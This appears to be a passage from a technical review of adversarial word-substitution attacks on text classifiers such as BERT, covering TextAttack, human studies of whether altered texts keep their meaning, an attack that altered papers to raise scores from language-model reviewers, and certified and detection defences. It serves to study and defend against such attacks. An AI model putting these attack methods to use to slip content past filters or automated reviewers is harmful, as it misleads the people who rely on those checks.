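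TextAttack has some support for large language models. Its documentation describes two wrappers, one for models from the Hugging Face library and one for OpenAI's models. In the source code, the OpenAI wrapper defaults to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, though users can name a newer one. Both wrappers take a list of prompts and return the model's replies.

Version 0.3.10 introduced a tool that combines these wrappers with augmentation. It rewords a prompt several times and collects a reply to each rewording. In the example on the project's page, a small model classifies "This movie is great!" as positive or negative. The tool changes "movie" to "film" in one rewording and "great" to "fabulous" or "wonderful" in others, and the model outputs "positive" every time.

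This is a much weaker test than TextFooler because the tool produces its rewordings without using the model's replies, so it can't build on a change that nearly worked. To run TextFooler on a chat model, a user would have to write a wrapper that turns the model's output into a score for each label. Many online services return only text, so the attack has no scores to use. Version 0.3.9 added a goal function for hard-label classification, but TextFooler's word ranking still relies on small changes in probability.

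None of the goal functions listed for the 21 recipes tests whether a chat model has complied with a harmful request. A researcher using TextAttack for jailbreaks would have to add that test, including a judge to read the replies.

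## 2020–2025: Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An altered text can pass an attack's automatic checks and still mean something different from the original, in which case the model's new answer may be correct. Between 2020 and 2025, several research groups asked people to read the altered texts and found that the best-known attacks often change a text's meaning, although readers still give many of the altered texts their original label.

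### Four conditions for an altered text

Morris and colleagues, several of whom also developed TextAttack, sort the conditions that researchers place on altered texts into four types. For each type, they give an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the condition.

| Constraint | What it requires | Version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "Summer's day" becomes "winter's day" |
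| Grammaticality | The text gains no grammatical errors | "Shall I compare" becomes "Shall I compares" |
| Overlap | The text keeps most of its characters | Heavy misspelling, with "5umm3r's" for "summer's" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Some attacks are designed to violate one of the four conditions. Misspelling attacks introduce errors into the text, and a full paraphrase may share few characters with the original. Synonym attacks are supposed to meet all four. Jin and colleagues, for example, claim that TextFooler preserves the meaning, the grammar and the label a person would give.

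### Asking about similarity or about meaning

Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. asked people how similar the altered texts were to the originals. Morris et al. argue that this is the wrong question, because people may call two texts similar merely for sharing most of their words. For example, a line about a summer's day shares most of its words with the same line about a winter's day but has a different meaning.

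Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for an acceptable attack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten crowd workers rated each one.

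Texts that TextFooler altered to fool BERT averaged 3.28, and texts that the genetic attack altered to fool a recurrent network averaged 2.70. A score of 3 means "not sure", so the typical worker was undecided about TextFooler and leaned towards saying the genetic attack had changed the meaning.

TextFooler scored 3.37 on film-review sentences, where Jin and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1. The wording of the question probably explains part of that gap, but the two studies also used different judges and attacked different models, and Morris and colleagues don't report asking the same people both questions. In their study, only about five of the ten workers, on average, chose the most common answer, so the rating of any single text is uncertain.

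In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge individual word replacements instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT with four of TextAttack's recipes, on news stories and Yelp reviews. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and 100 replacements inside a short extract. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

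| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's results worsened the most when workers could see the context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most PWWS replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. BAE did worst, even though its minimum sentence similarity was the highest of the four. Its replacements fit the sentence but often differ in meaning from the original words.

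Workers can give wrong answers even to a direct question about meaning. Hauser and colleagues found in a trial run that many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They then added a note saying that the question was not whether both words fit the same context, and used pairs with obvious answers to screen out careless workers.

### How "riveting" became "baffling"

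Morris and colleagues give the example of a film-review sentence that praises "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but a person who could make sense of the new sentence would probably call it negative too.

The sentence passed all of TextFooler's checks. "Baffling" is an adjective like "riveting", and "motorbike" is a noun like "ride", so the replacements passed the part-of-speech filter. They also had to be close enough to the original words in the counter-fitted embeddings.

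Chiang and Lee tested how well closeness between word embeddings separates synonyms for the right sense of a word from other replacements. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, the embeddings scored 0.98 against antonyms and 0.90 against random common words, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. Each word has a single vector for all its senses, so the vector for "ride" covers both an enjoyable film and a trip on a vehicle.

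The sentence encoder may not have been applied to this example, because the sentence has 13 words and TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the encoder check on texts shorter than 15 words.

The similarity check might not have helped anyway. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news stories and used the encoder to score how similar the results were to the originals. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms. Even random common words kept the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already attacked the encoders by swapping in antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high.

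Word and sentence similarity scores are somewhat informative. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a replacement when either score was higher. But attacks tend to find the cases where a high score is misleading.

TextFooler's sentence check also lets the meaning drift. Hauser and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the attack in three ways:

| Sentence check | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
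|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compares with the previous version, as released | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compares with the original, same minimum | 25.0% | 49.2% |

As released, the similarity check rejected almost no altered texts. Comparing each altered text to the original, while keeping the same minimum similarity score, cut the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points on news and 41 on Yelp.

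A grammar checker catches many flawed substitutions, though it would have missed the "motorbike" sentence, which has no obvious grammatical error. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, on the original and altered texts. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 pairs of texts, "a" or "an" came before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions, as when "a grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick".

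Few of the candidate words were synonyms of the words they were meant to replace. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news stories. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms for the sense used in the story. About one was a synonym for another sense, and between one and two were other forms of the same word. BERT's suggestions contained fewer synonyms for the right sense, with 0.14 in 30 when the original word was in BERT's input and 0.08 when it was not.

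These figures make the lists look slightly worse than they are. WordNet often gives only one or two synonyms for a sense. For "recommend" as film reviewers use it, WordNet gives only "commend", so any list of 30 will consist mostly of other words. Some of those may be good replacements, but Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them.

The odd words also help explain why the attacks work so well. Hauser and colleagues found that on AG's News, the median word TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in BERT's training data for the task, while the median replacement appeared 18 times. About 67% of the removed words were most common in stories with the correct label, compared with 25% of the replacements. Many replacements are therefore evidence for a different label, as the changed film rating was in PWWS's attack on a negative review.

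### What stricter constraints leave

Morris and colleagues next built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search but accepts far fewer replacements. It raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and rejects texts in which LanguageTool finds new errors. The researchers set both minimums by asking people whether word pairs and altered texts at different levels of similarity kept the original meaning, and looking for the level at which the average answer was "agree".

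The results for BERT were very different from TextFooler's:

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

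The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The word-similarity minimum caused most of the drop. Removing only this minimum raised the rate to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the sentence check raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check changed it very little.

TFAdjusted still fooled BERT on a small share of texts, and some of those texts clearly kept their meaning. In one review, it changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", which is slightly awkward but no less positive, and BERT's label went from negative to positive. A model that fails on 5% to 15% of texts in this way has a real weakness, but a much smaller one than TextFooler's results suggest.

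The exact size of the weakness is harder to determine. Hauser and colleagues object that the minimums of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject some replacements that people would accept. They tried intermediate settings, always comparing the altered text with the original. With minimums of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news stories and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. With 0.8 and 0.90, the rates were 7.5% and 11.1%. The Yelp results differ by more than 30 percentage points between these two settings, and neither setting lets through only good replacements.

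TFAdjusted also accepts some ungrammatical texts. Chiang and Lee noticed that it often only puts a verb in the wrong form. Different forms of a word have very similar vectors, so a high minimum for word similarity favours these swaps. TFAdjusted uses LanguageTool to reject ungrammatical swaps, but when Chiang and Lee gave LanguageTool sentences in which they had put an average of 4.37 verbs in the wrong form, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted adds no grammatical errors, but they measured this with LanguageTool, the attack's own filter.

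However, a wrong verb form rarely changes the meaning. If a classifier changes its label because "compare" became "compares", a careless writer could trigger the same mistake. These texts break the grammar constraint but are still a fair test of a sentiment model.

Morris and colleagues also checked whether TextFooler owed its higher success rate than the genetic attack to a better search. They ran both searches on film-review sentences with the same constraints and BERT as the target:

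| Constraints | Success, TextFooler's greedy search | Success, genetic search | Queries, greedy | Queries, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better both times, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. TextFooler still finds nearly as many adversarial examples with a small fraction of the queries, which may matter more to a tester than a difference of one to four percentage points in success rate.

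The TextAttack documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* reprints the abstract of Morris and colleagues' paper. The TextFooler recipe still uses the original, looser settings, so anyone who runs it unchanged will probably get a high success rate and many altered texts with a different meaning.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

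Hauser and colleagues give the harshest estimate of how many attacks are invalid. They call an attack valid only if every replacement in it preserves the meaning. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that replace $i$ words, and $v$ is the share of replacements that people rate as acceptable, their estimate is

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

For TextFooler, $v$ is 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Since most attacks replace several words, the estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This calculation is the source of the paper's headline claim that between 96% and 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning.

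The formula assumes that whether one replacement in a text is acceptable is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false, but think it makes their estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The estimate could also be too low, because acceptable replacements may cluster in certain texts, such as those with many ordinary words that have close synonyms. In the extreme case, if every attack changed the same number of words and all the acceptable replacements fell in the same texts, 24% of TextFooler's successful attacks would be valid. The study's ratings were of single replacements, so they can't show how often whole texts keep their meaning.

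A larger problem is that Hauser and colleagues' definition makes an attack invalid if one of several replacements alters a detail, even though a sentiment classifier only has to get the sentiment right. A negative review with one altered detail is usually still negative, so a model that classifies it as positive is wrong.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured labels directly, in a much larger study. They ran nine of TextAttack's recipes against sentiment models for film and business reviews, then showed the results to 378 people. The texts had at most 50 words. Each participant labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, said whether a computer had altered each one, and later compared other altered texts with their originals. These are the results for six of the nine attacks:

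| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Across all nine attacks, participants labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28% in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

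The attacks differ greatly in how well they preserve meaning. People labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. On BAE's texts, their accuracy was close to what they would get by guessing between the two labels. When BAE changes a model's answer on a sentiment task, there is a good chance that a person's answer would change too.

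One study estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, while another found that people still label 86% of its texts correctly. The studies used different texts, but most of the gap comes from measuring different things. TextFooler seldom preserves the exact meaning of all the text it changes, but it usually preserves the sentiment of a short review, so most of its successes on such reviews are probably real errors by the model.

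This may not hold for other tasks. In natural language inference, the correct answer can depend on a single word, and people were much less accurate on MultiNLI pairs after BERT-Attack had altered them. A rating of exact meaning is a better guide there than for film reviews.

### Whether readers notice

An altered text can keep its label and still look strange. Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers a mix of original film-review sentences and TextFooler's versions, and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals. With TFAdjusted's texts, their accuracy dropped to 58.8%.

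Dyrmishi and colleagues found much the same across nine attacks. Participants flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they suspected a text, they identified 45.3% of the changed words. In a separate task, where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4%.

Those figures may be somewhat high for an ordinary run of an attack. The researchers picked texts so that lightly and heavily changed ones were equally common, with up to 40% of the words changed, and people were more suspicious of texts with more changes. The limit for the genetic attacks was 20%, which may partly explain why the faster genetic attack looked least suspicious.

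Participants were suspicious of 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", compared with 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people found more grammatical errors in texts they took for human writing than in texts they suspected. BERT-Attack's texts had the fewest errors when people read them alone but the most new errors when people compared them with the originals. These results are strange, but they would make sense if the analysis had reversed the answers to one question. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant it had no errors. Until someone checks this, the study is weak evidence that grammar doesn't affect suspicion.

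Tonni and colleagues studied how suspicious altered texts seem to readers in a 2025 article in *Computational Linguistics*. Changes are easier to miss in long documents than in 50-word texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered scientific papers to raise the scores that GPT-4o and three other language models gave them as automated reviewers. They then asked 31 master's and PhD students with a background in the field to identify the attacked papers and find the altered paragraphs. They report that these readers could miss the changes.

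A change that is hard to notice can still reverse the meaning of a text. In one example from Lin and colleagues, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" in a paper's claim. A tired reviewer could easily miss this, but the paper now describes a different task. TextFooler's version of the same sentence calls the researchers' model a "paragon", which most readers would notice at once but which changes the claim less.

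Lin and colleagues say the word-level attacks preserve the original meaning because the changed sentences scored about 0.98 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure. On the same measure, pairs of human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.840, and pairs of reviews of different papers averaged 0.847. Whole reviews are not single sentences, but a measure that can't distinguish these two kinds of pairs is unlikely to detect that "implicit" has been changed to "explicit".

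### What an attacker needs

Some researchers doubt that altered texts need to look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complain that most studies mix up different uses of adversarial texts, such as exposing security risks, evaluating models and producing extra training data. They argue that security researchers should test the systems that people actually attack and start from the attackers' goals. They released Advbench, a collection of datasets for security tasks, and a simple attack based on hand-written rules. They found this attack more practical than earlier methods.

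A spammer wants a message to get through the filter and still make sense to the recipient. If a few clumsy words achieve that, the spammer has no reason to run thousands of queries looking for elegant ones. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who shares an illegal copy of a PDF and alters the text so that software won't recognise it. The people who download it may know about the changes and not mind, as long as the document says the same thing.

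Other attackers do have to fool a person. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a fake news story that got past an automatic detector after an attack swapped in names such as "Donald Hobo". Few readers would believe that story, so the attack failed in its purpose even though it fooled the detector. The same goes for a phishing email in awkward English. Because only some attackers have to fool a person, Dyrmishi and colleagues say that their results don't make any attack "worse than claimed" in general, and ask researchers to state which system and which attacker they have in mind.

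Even an attacker who doesn't care about style has to preserve the text's harmful meaning. If a substitution turns a threat into a harmless remark, a filter that lets the remark through has classified it correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues make this point about altered hate speech that readers no longer find hateful.

Someone who only wants to measure a model's robustness, like the spammer, doesn't need to worry about whether readers would suspect the text. But the correct answer must stay the same, or the attack's success rate will include cases where the model was right. AdvGLUE, a later benchmark, therefore excludes invalid examples. How much of the original meaning must survive depends on the task. "Clever traits" is close enough for a film review, but swapping "implicit" for "explicit" is too large a change for a scientific paper.

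## 2019–2026: Training, certificates and detection as defences

Synonym substitutions fool classifiers on some texts even under strict constraints, so researchers have looked for defences. The simplest is to attack the training texts, give each altered text the label of its original, and train the model on both. Researchers have also tried to prove that no substitution from a fixed list can change a prediction, or to detect altered inputs.

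### Training on altered texts

Ren and colleagues used PWWS to make 4,000 altered film reviews from the IMDB training set. They trained a classifier on these and the ordinary reviews, and reported that it became more robust as they added more altered reviews. Alzantot and colleagues had seen no such gain from training on 1,000 altered reviews. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, but this raised its after-attack accuracy on MR film-review sentences only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

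TextAttack's developers got a larger improvement with a recurrent network. Training on TextFooler's output raised the network's accuracy under attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered texts from 77.30% to 61.85%. TextFooler's success rate therefore fell from about 97% to 52%. Anyone who rarely faces an attacker would be better off with the original network. Poor training examples may explain some of the lost accuracy, since an altered text that no longer fits its label teaches the model a wrong answer.

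Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, trained BERT with one to four altered versions of each training sentence in SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. Adding versions made BERT more robust to TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS at first, but the improvement levelled off at three or four versions per sentence.

Adversarial training against one attack may not protect a model against another, because the model learns about the particular replacements it has seen. For example, a model trained on PWWS examples might see "I highly urge it" in a positive review. This teaches it something about "urge" but nothing about "inordinately", which BERT-Attack might use in the same sentence. Running the same attack again on the retrained model may also expose new weaknesses.

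Wang and colleagues tested a defence called DNE, which trains the model on blends of each word's vector with those of its synonyms. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, DNE raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 2.3% to 22.0% under TextFooler and from 4.4% to 19.2% under PWWS. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. On SST-2, DNE lowered BERT's accuracy under TextBugger from 30.4% to 24.1%.

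Other training methods shift the word vectors in whichever direction most increases the model's error, so they don't require a word-substitution attack. Goodfellow and colleagues did much the same with pixels. One of these methods, PGD, raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attack from 6.3% to 12.6%. In a separate timing test, PGD took 3.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Checking every substitution at once

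A text with ten replaceable words and eight synonyms for each has $9^{10}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion. Checking them all at 1,000 texts a second would take 40 days, so researchers looked for a way to cover every version without testing each one.

A certificate is a proof that no substitution within a declared set changes a model's prediction on a given input. If $S(x)$ contains every text that the declared synonyms can produce from $x$, the proof must establish that

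$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

In 2019, Jia and colleagues obtained certificates with interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used the same technique in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, arguing that training on altered texts was unlikely to find the worst case among so many combinations.

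As a toy example, suppose a model represents each word as a single number, and the text is "good fun". The number for "good", $a$, is 0.8, and its permitted synonyms range from 0.6 to 0.9. The number for "fun", $b$, is 0.7, and its synonyms go down to 0.5. The model computes two intermediate values from $a$ and $b$, combines them into a score $s$, and labels the text positive if $s$ is above zero.

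| | Original text | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ ("good") | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $b$ ("fun") | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $h_1 = a + b$ | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| $h_2 = \max(0, a - b)$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $s = h_1 - 2h_2$ | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Each row uses only the limits from the rows above. The lowest possible score combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which gives $1.1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. This is above zero, so no permitted combination of synonyms can make the model label the text negative, and nobody had to test the combinations one by one.

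The limits are safe but too wide, because the lowest $h_1$ requires $a = 0.6$ and the highest $h_2$ requires $a = 0.9$, and no single text can have both. The real minimum score among permitted texts is 0.6. If the model subtracted three times $h_2$ instead of twice, the calculated minimum would be −0.1 and there would be no certificate, although the real minimum would be 0.2. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

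Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to minimise the highest error that the intervals allow, which makes the intervals much narrower. Their models got about 75% of examples right on both IMDB and SNLI when an attacker chose the substitutions. On IMDB, an ordinary model got 12% right and one trained on augmented data got 41%. These accuracies under attack can be higher than the share of texts with a certificate.

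The training also makes the model less accurate on ordinary texts. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) report results for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. IBP lowered its accuracy from 89.1% to 77.6% on unaltered IMDB reviews and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers.

Interval bounds also get wider as a network gets deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the width grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the intervals doubled at each of BERT's 12 layers, they would end up 4,096 times as wide, and the lowest possible score would almost always be below zero.

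### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced a form of randomised smoothing that uses only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and runs the model on all of them. The prediction is the label the model gives most often.

The proof depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "film" with "movie". If the two words have exactly the same list of random replacements, the copies of the altered text follow the same distribution as the copies of the original, so the expected votes are identical. If the lists only partly overlap, the votes can differ by at most the part that doesn't. Let $g_y(x)$ be the share of votes for label $y$ on text $x$, and let $q$ be the largest possible difference between the two distributions. Then

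$$g_y(x') \geq g_y(x) - q$$

With two labels, the prediction cannot change if $g_y(x) - q$ is above one half. Suppose each permitted replacement shares 90% of its list with the original word, and the attacker changes two words. At least $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the distribution is unaffected, so $q$ is at most 0.19. A label with 75% of the votes keeps at least 56% and gets a certificate. If the attacker can change four words, $q$ can be as high as 0.34, and the guaranteed share falls to 41%, which is too low for a certificate.

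The method estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee covers the voting system but not a single run of the same network.

SAFER only needs the model's output, so it can be used with BERT. Ye and colleagues tested it on IMDB and Amazon reviews, and believed they were the first to get usefully high certified accuracy on a system of that size. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, from 2022, also describes SAFER as a way around another limit of IBP, which is that IBP doesn't apply to models that read characters or pieces of words.

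With voting, longer and more similar synonym lists give stronger certificates, but they also connect words with unrelated meanings. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82% as its settings became more robust. The paper's own method, CISS, had a certified robustness of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, about seven points higher than the next best method on each.

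### Outside the declared set

A certificate covers one input and one list of permitted substitutions. In the toy example, an attacker might replace "good" with a permitted synonym at 0.9 and "fun" with an unlisted word at 0.2. The score would be $1.1 - 2 \times 0.7 = -0.3$, and the label would change. The certificate would still be correct because it doesn't cover the unlisted word. A synonym list also leaves out misspellings, inserted words and paraphrases, and Bouri and Saoud point out that real attackers don't have to use the defender's list.

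A substitution list that includes words with different meanings also weakens the guarantee. If "cheaper" is on the list for "expensive", a certified model must give the same label with either word, even when the correct label changes. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction was right, so researchers usually count only texts that are both certified and correctly labelled by the model.

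SAFER gave BERT almost no protection in two later tests with standard attacks. Wang and colleagues measured an after-attack accuracy of 7.6% with SAFER and 6.3% for ordinary BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. On IMDB, Bouri and Saoud list 9.5% with SAFER and 10.3% without it. These results don't contradict SAFER's proof, because TextFooler can use words outside SAFER's lists.

The SST-2 test may not have used the full voting system either. Wang and colleagues list SAFER as being as fast as ordinary BERT, and DNE as taking three times as long. The two methods' robustness gains seem to be swapped, so the times may be too. But even three runs per text would be far too few for a meaningful vote.

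None of the work described here certifies a model larger than BERT, which is much smaller than current chat models. Randomised smoothing could in principle work with a larger model because it needs no access to the weights. But each certificate requires running the model many times, and each run takes more compute as the model grows.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud train models to react less to changes in the word vectors. Their growth bound matrix $M$ (GBM) has an entry for every pair of an input number $x_j$ and an output number $F_i$, and each entry is a ceiling on how steeply that output can change with that input. If a substitution changes the inputs by $\delta$, then

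$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$$

They add the sum of all the entries to the training loss. Suppose, for example, that every entry is 0.01. Their substitutions move a word's 300-number vector by a distance of at most 0.5, so the absolute changes add up to at most 8.7 and the output moves by at most 0.087. Ten substitutions could move it by up to 0.87. The correct label's score could fall by that much while a rival's rises by the same amount, so a certificate would require the correct label to lead by more than 1.74.

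The paper's "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB matches the BiLSTM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack and doesn't come from this kind of calculation. The genetic attack and PWWS both caused more errors, reducing the same network's accuracy to 77.8% and 76.8%. The matrix for a recurrent network also describes only one step of reading, and a certificate for a whole text would have to combine all the steps.

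The method worked well as an ordinary defence in these tests. PWWS reduced the undefended BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.1% to 0.2%. With the method, accuracy under attack was 76.8%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews did not fall. S4, a newer type of sequence model, benefited less, with after-attack accuracies of 42.6% to 52.6%. When BERT supplied the word vectors, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6% on a sample of 500 reviews. However, the matrix starts from BERT's output, so the method does not limit how much replacing one word changes BERT's vectors for the other words.

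Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit curvature, which is how quickly the steepness itself changes. Their bound adds a second term:

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|$$

Here $T$ contains the upper bounds on curvature. For the same matrix $M$, the guarantee is looser than the earlier one, although the paper describes it as tighter. The earlier paper proved that the first term alone limits the change, so the second can only loosen the bound. Training for low curvature could still make a model more robust in practice.

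The reported gains depend on comparing results from different sets of texts. Bouri and colleagues test S-GBT on 1,000 texts that the model already classifies correctly. The GBM figures they compare it with are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which describes a random sample of test texts. The last column below multiplies S-GBT's result by its ordinary accuracy to estimate its after-attack accuracy on all texts. All results are for particle swarm attacks.

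| Dataset and network | GBM, ordinary accuracy | GBM, under attack | S-GBT, ordinary accuracy | S-GBT, under attack as reported | S-GBT, estimate for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

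If the 2025 sample was random, S-GBT did worse than GBM in all four cases. The paper's headline figure of 90.7% certified accuracy is the CNN's result under attack on Yahoo! Answers. The CNN's accuracy on unaltered texts was only 63.3%, and certified accuracy over the whole test set can't exceed that.

Neither paper reports an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence being tested. S-GBT's tests cover only small convolutional and recurrent networks.

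### Removing the strongest direction

Wang and colleagues propose PuRe, a small module that changes how BERT summarises a text. BERT's last layer produces a vector for every token. PuRe finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of these vectors' combined size and removes it from each one:

$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1) v_1^\top$$

Each row of $X$ is one token's vector. The module removes each vector's component along $v_1$, the strongest direction, so if $v_1$ points along the first axis, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The idea is that common words cluster along this direction and give attackers a predictable target. The module then mixes the resulting vectors with a simple form of attention, which lets each token use information from the others, and averages them.

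On the full SST-2 test set, combining the attention step with removal of the strongest direction raised BERT's accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4% under TextFooler and from 13.8% to 36.0% under PWWS. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell only from 92.1% to 90.9%. Under TextFooler, removing the direction alone raised accuracy only to 10.3%, and the attention step alone raised it to 16.1%.

Some of the improvement may come from random noise, because PuRe finds $v_1$ with a fast, randomised method. When Wang and colleagues used the exact method on MRPC, accuracy under TextFooler was 3.9%, compared with 17.2% for the randomised version and 2.3% for ordinary BERT. They suggest the unpredictable results make attacks harder to build. Noise could hide the small score differences that TextFooler relies on. An adaptive attacker could run each candidate several times and average the scores, but the paper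 doesn't test this.

PuRe was much less effective on Qwen2.5, a generative language model. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under PWWS stayed at 16.9%. Removing the three strongest directions raised these accuracies to 13.2% and 21.9%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains extend to larger ones. They also acknowledge that their attacks, all from TextAttack, are several years old.

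### Spotting the replaced words

A detector tries to flag altered texts without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to pick out words that another model had replaced. Detecting synonym attacks is a similar task, so the paper uses ELECTRA without further training.

RTD-Guard works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
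2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier labels the text with and without the masks.
4. If its confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

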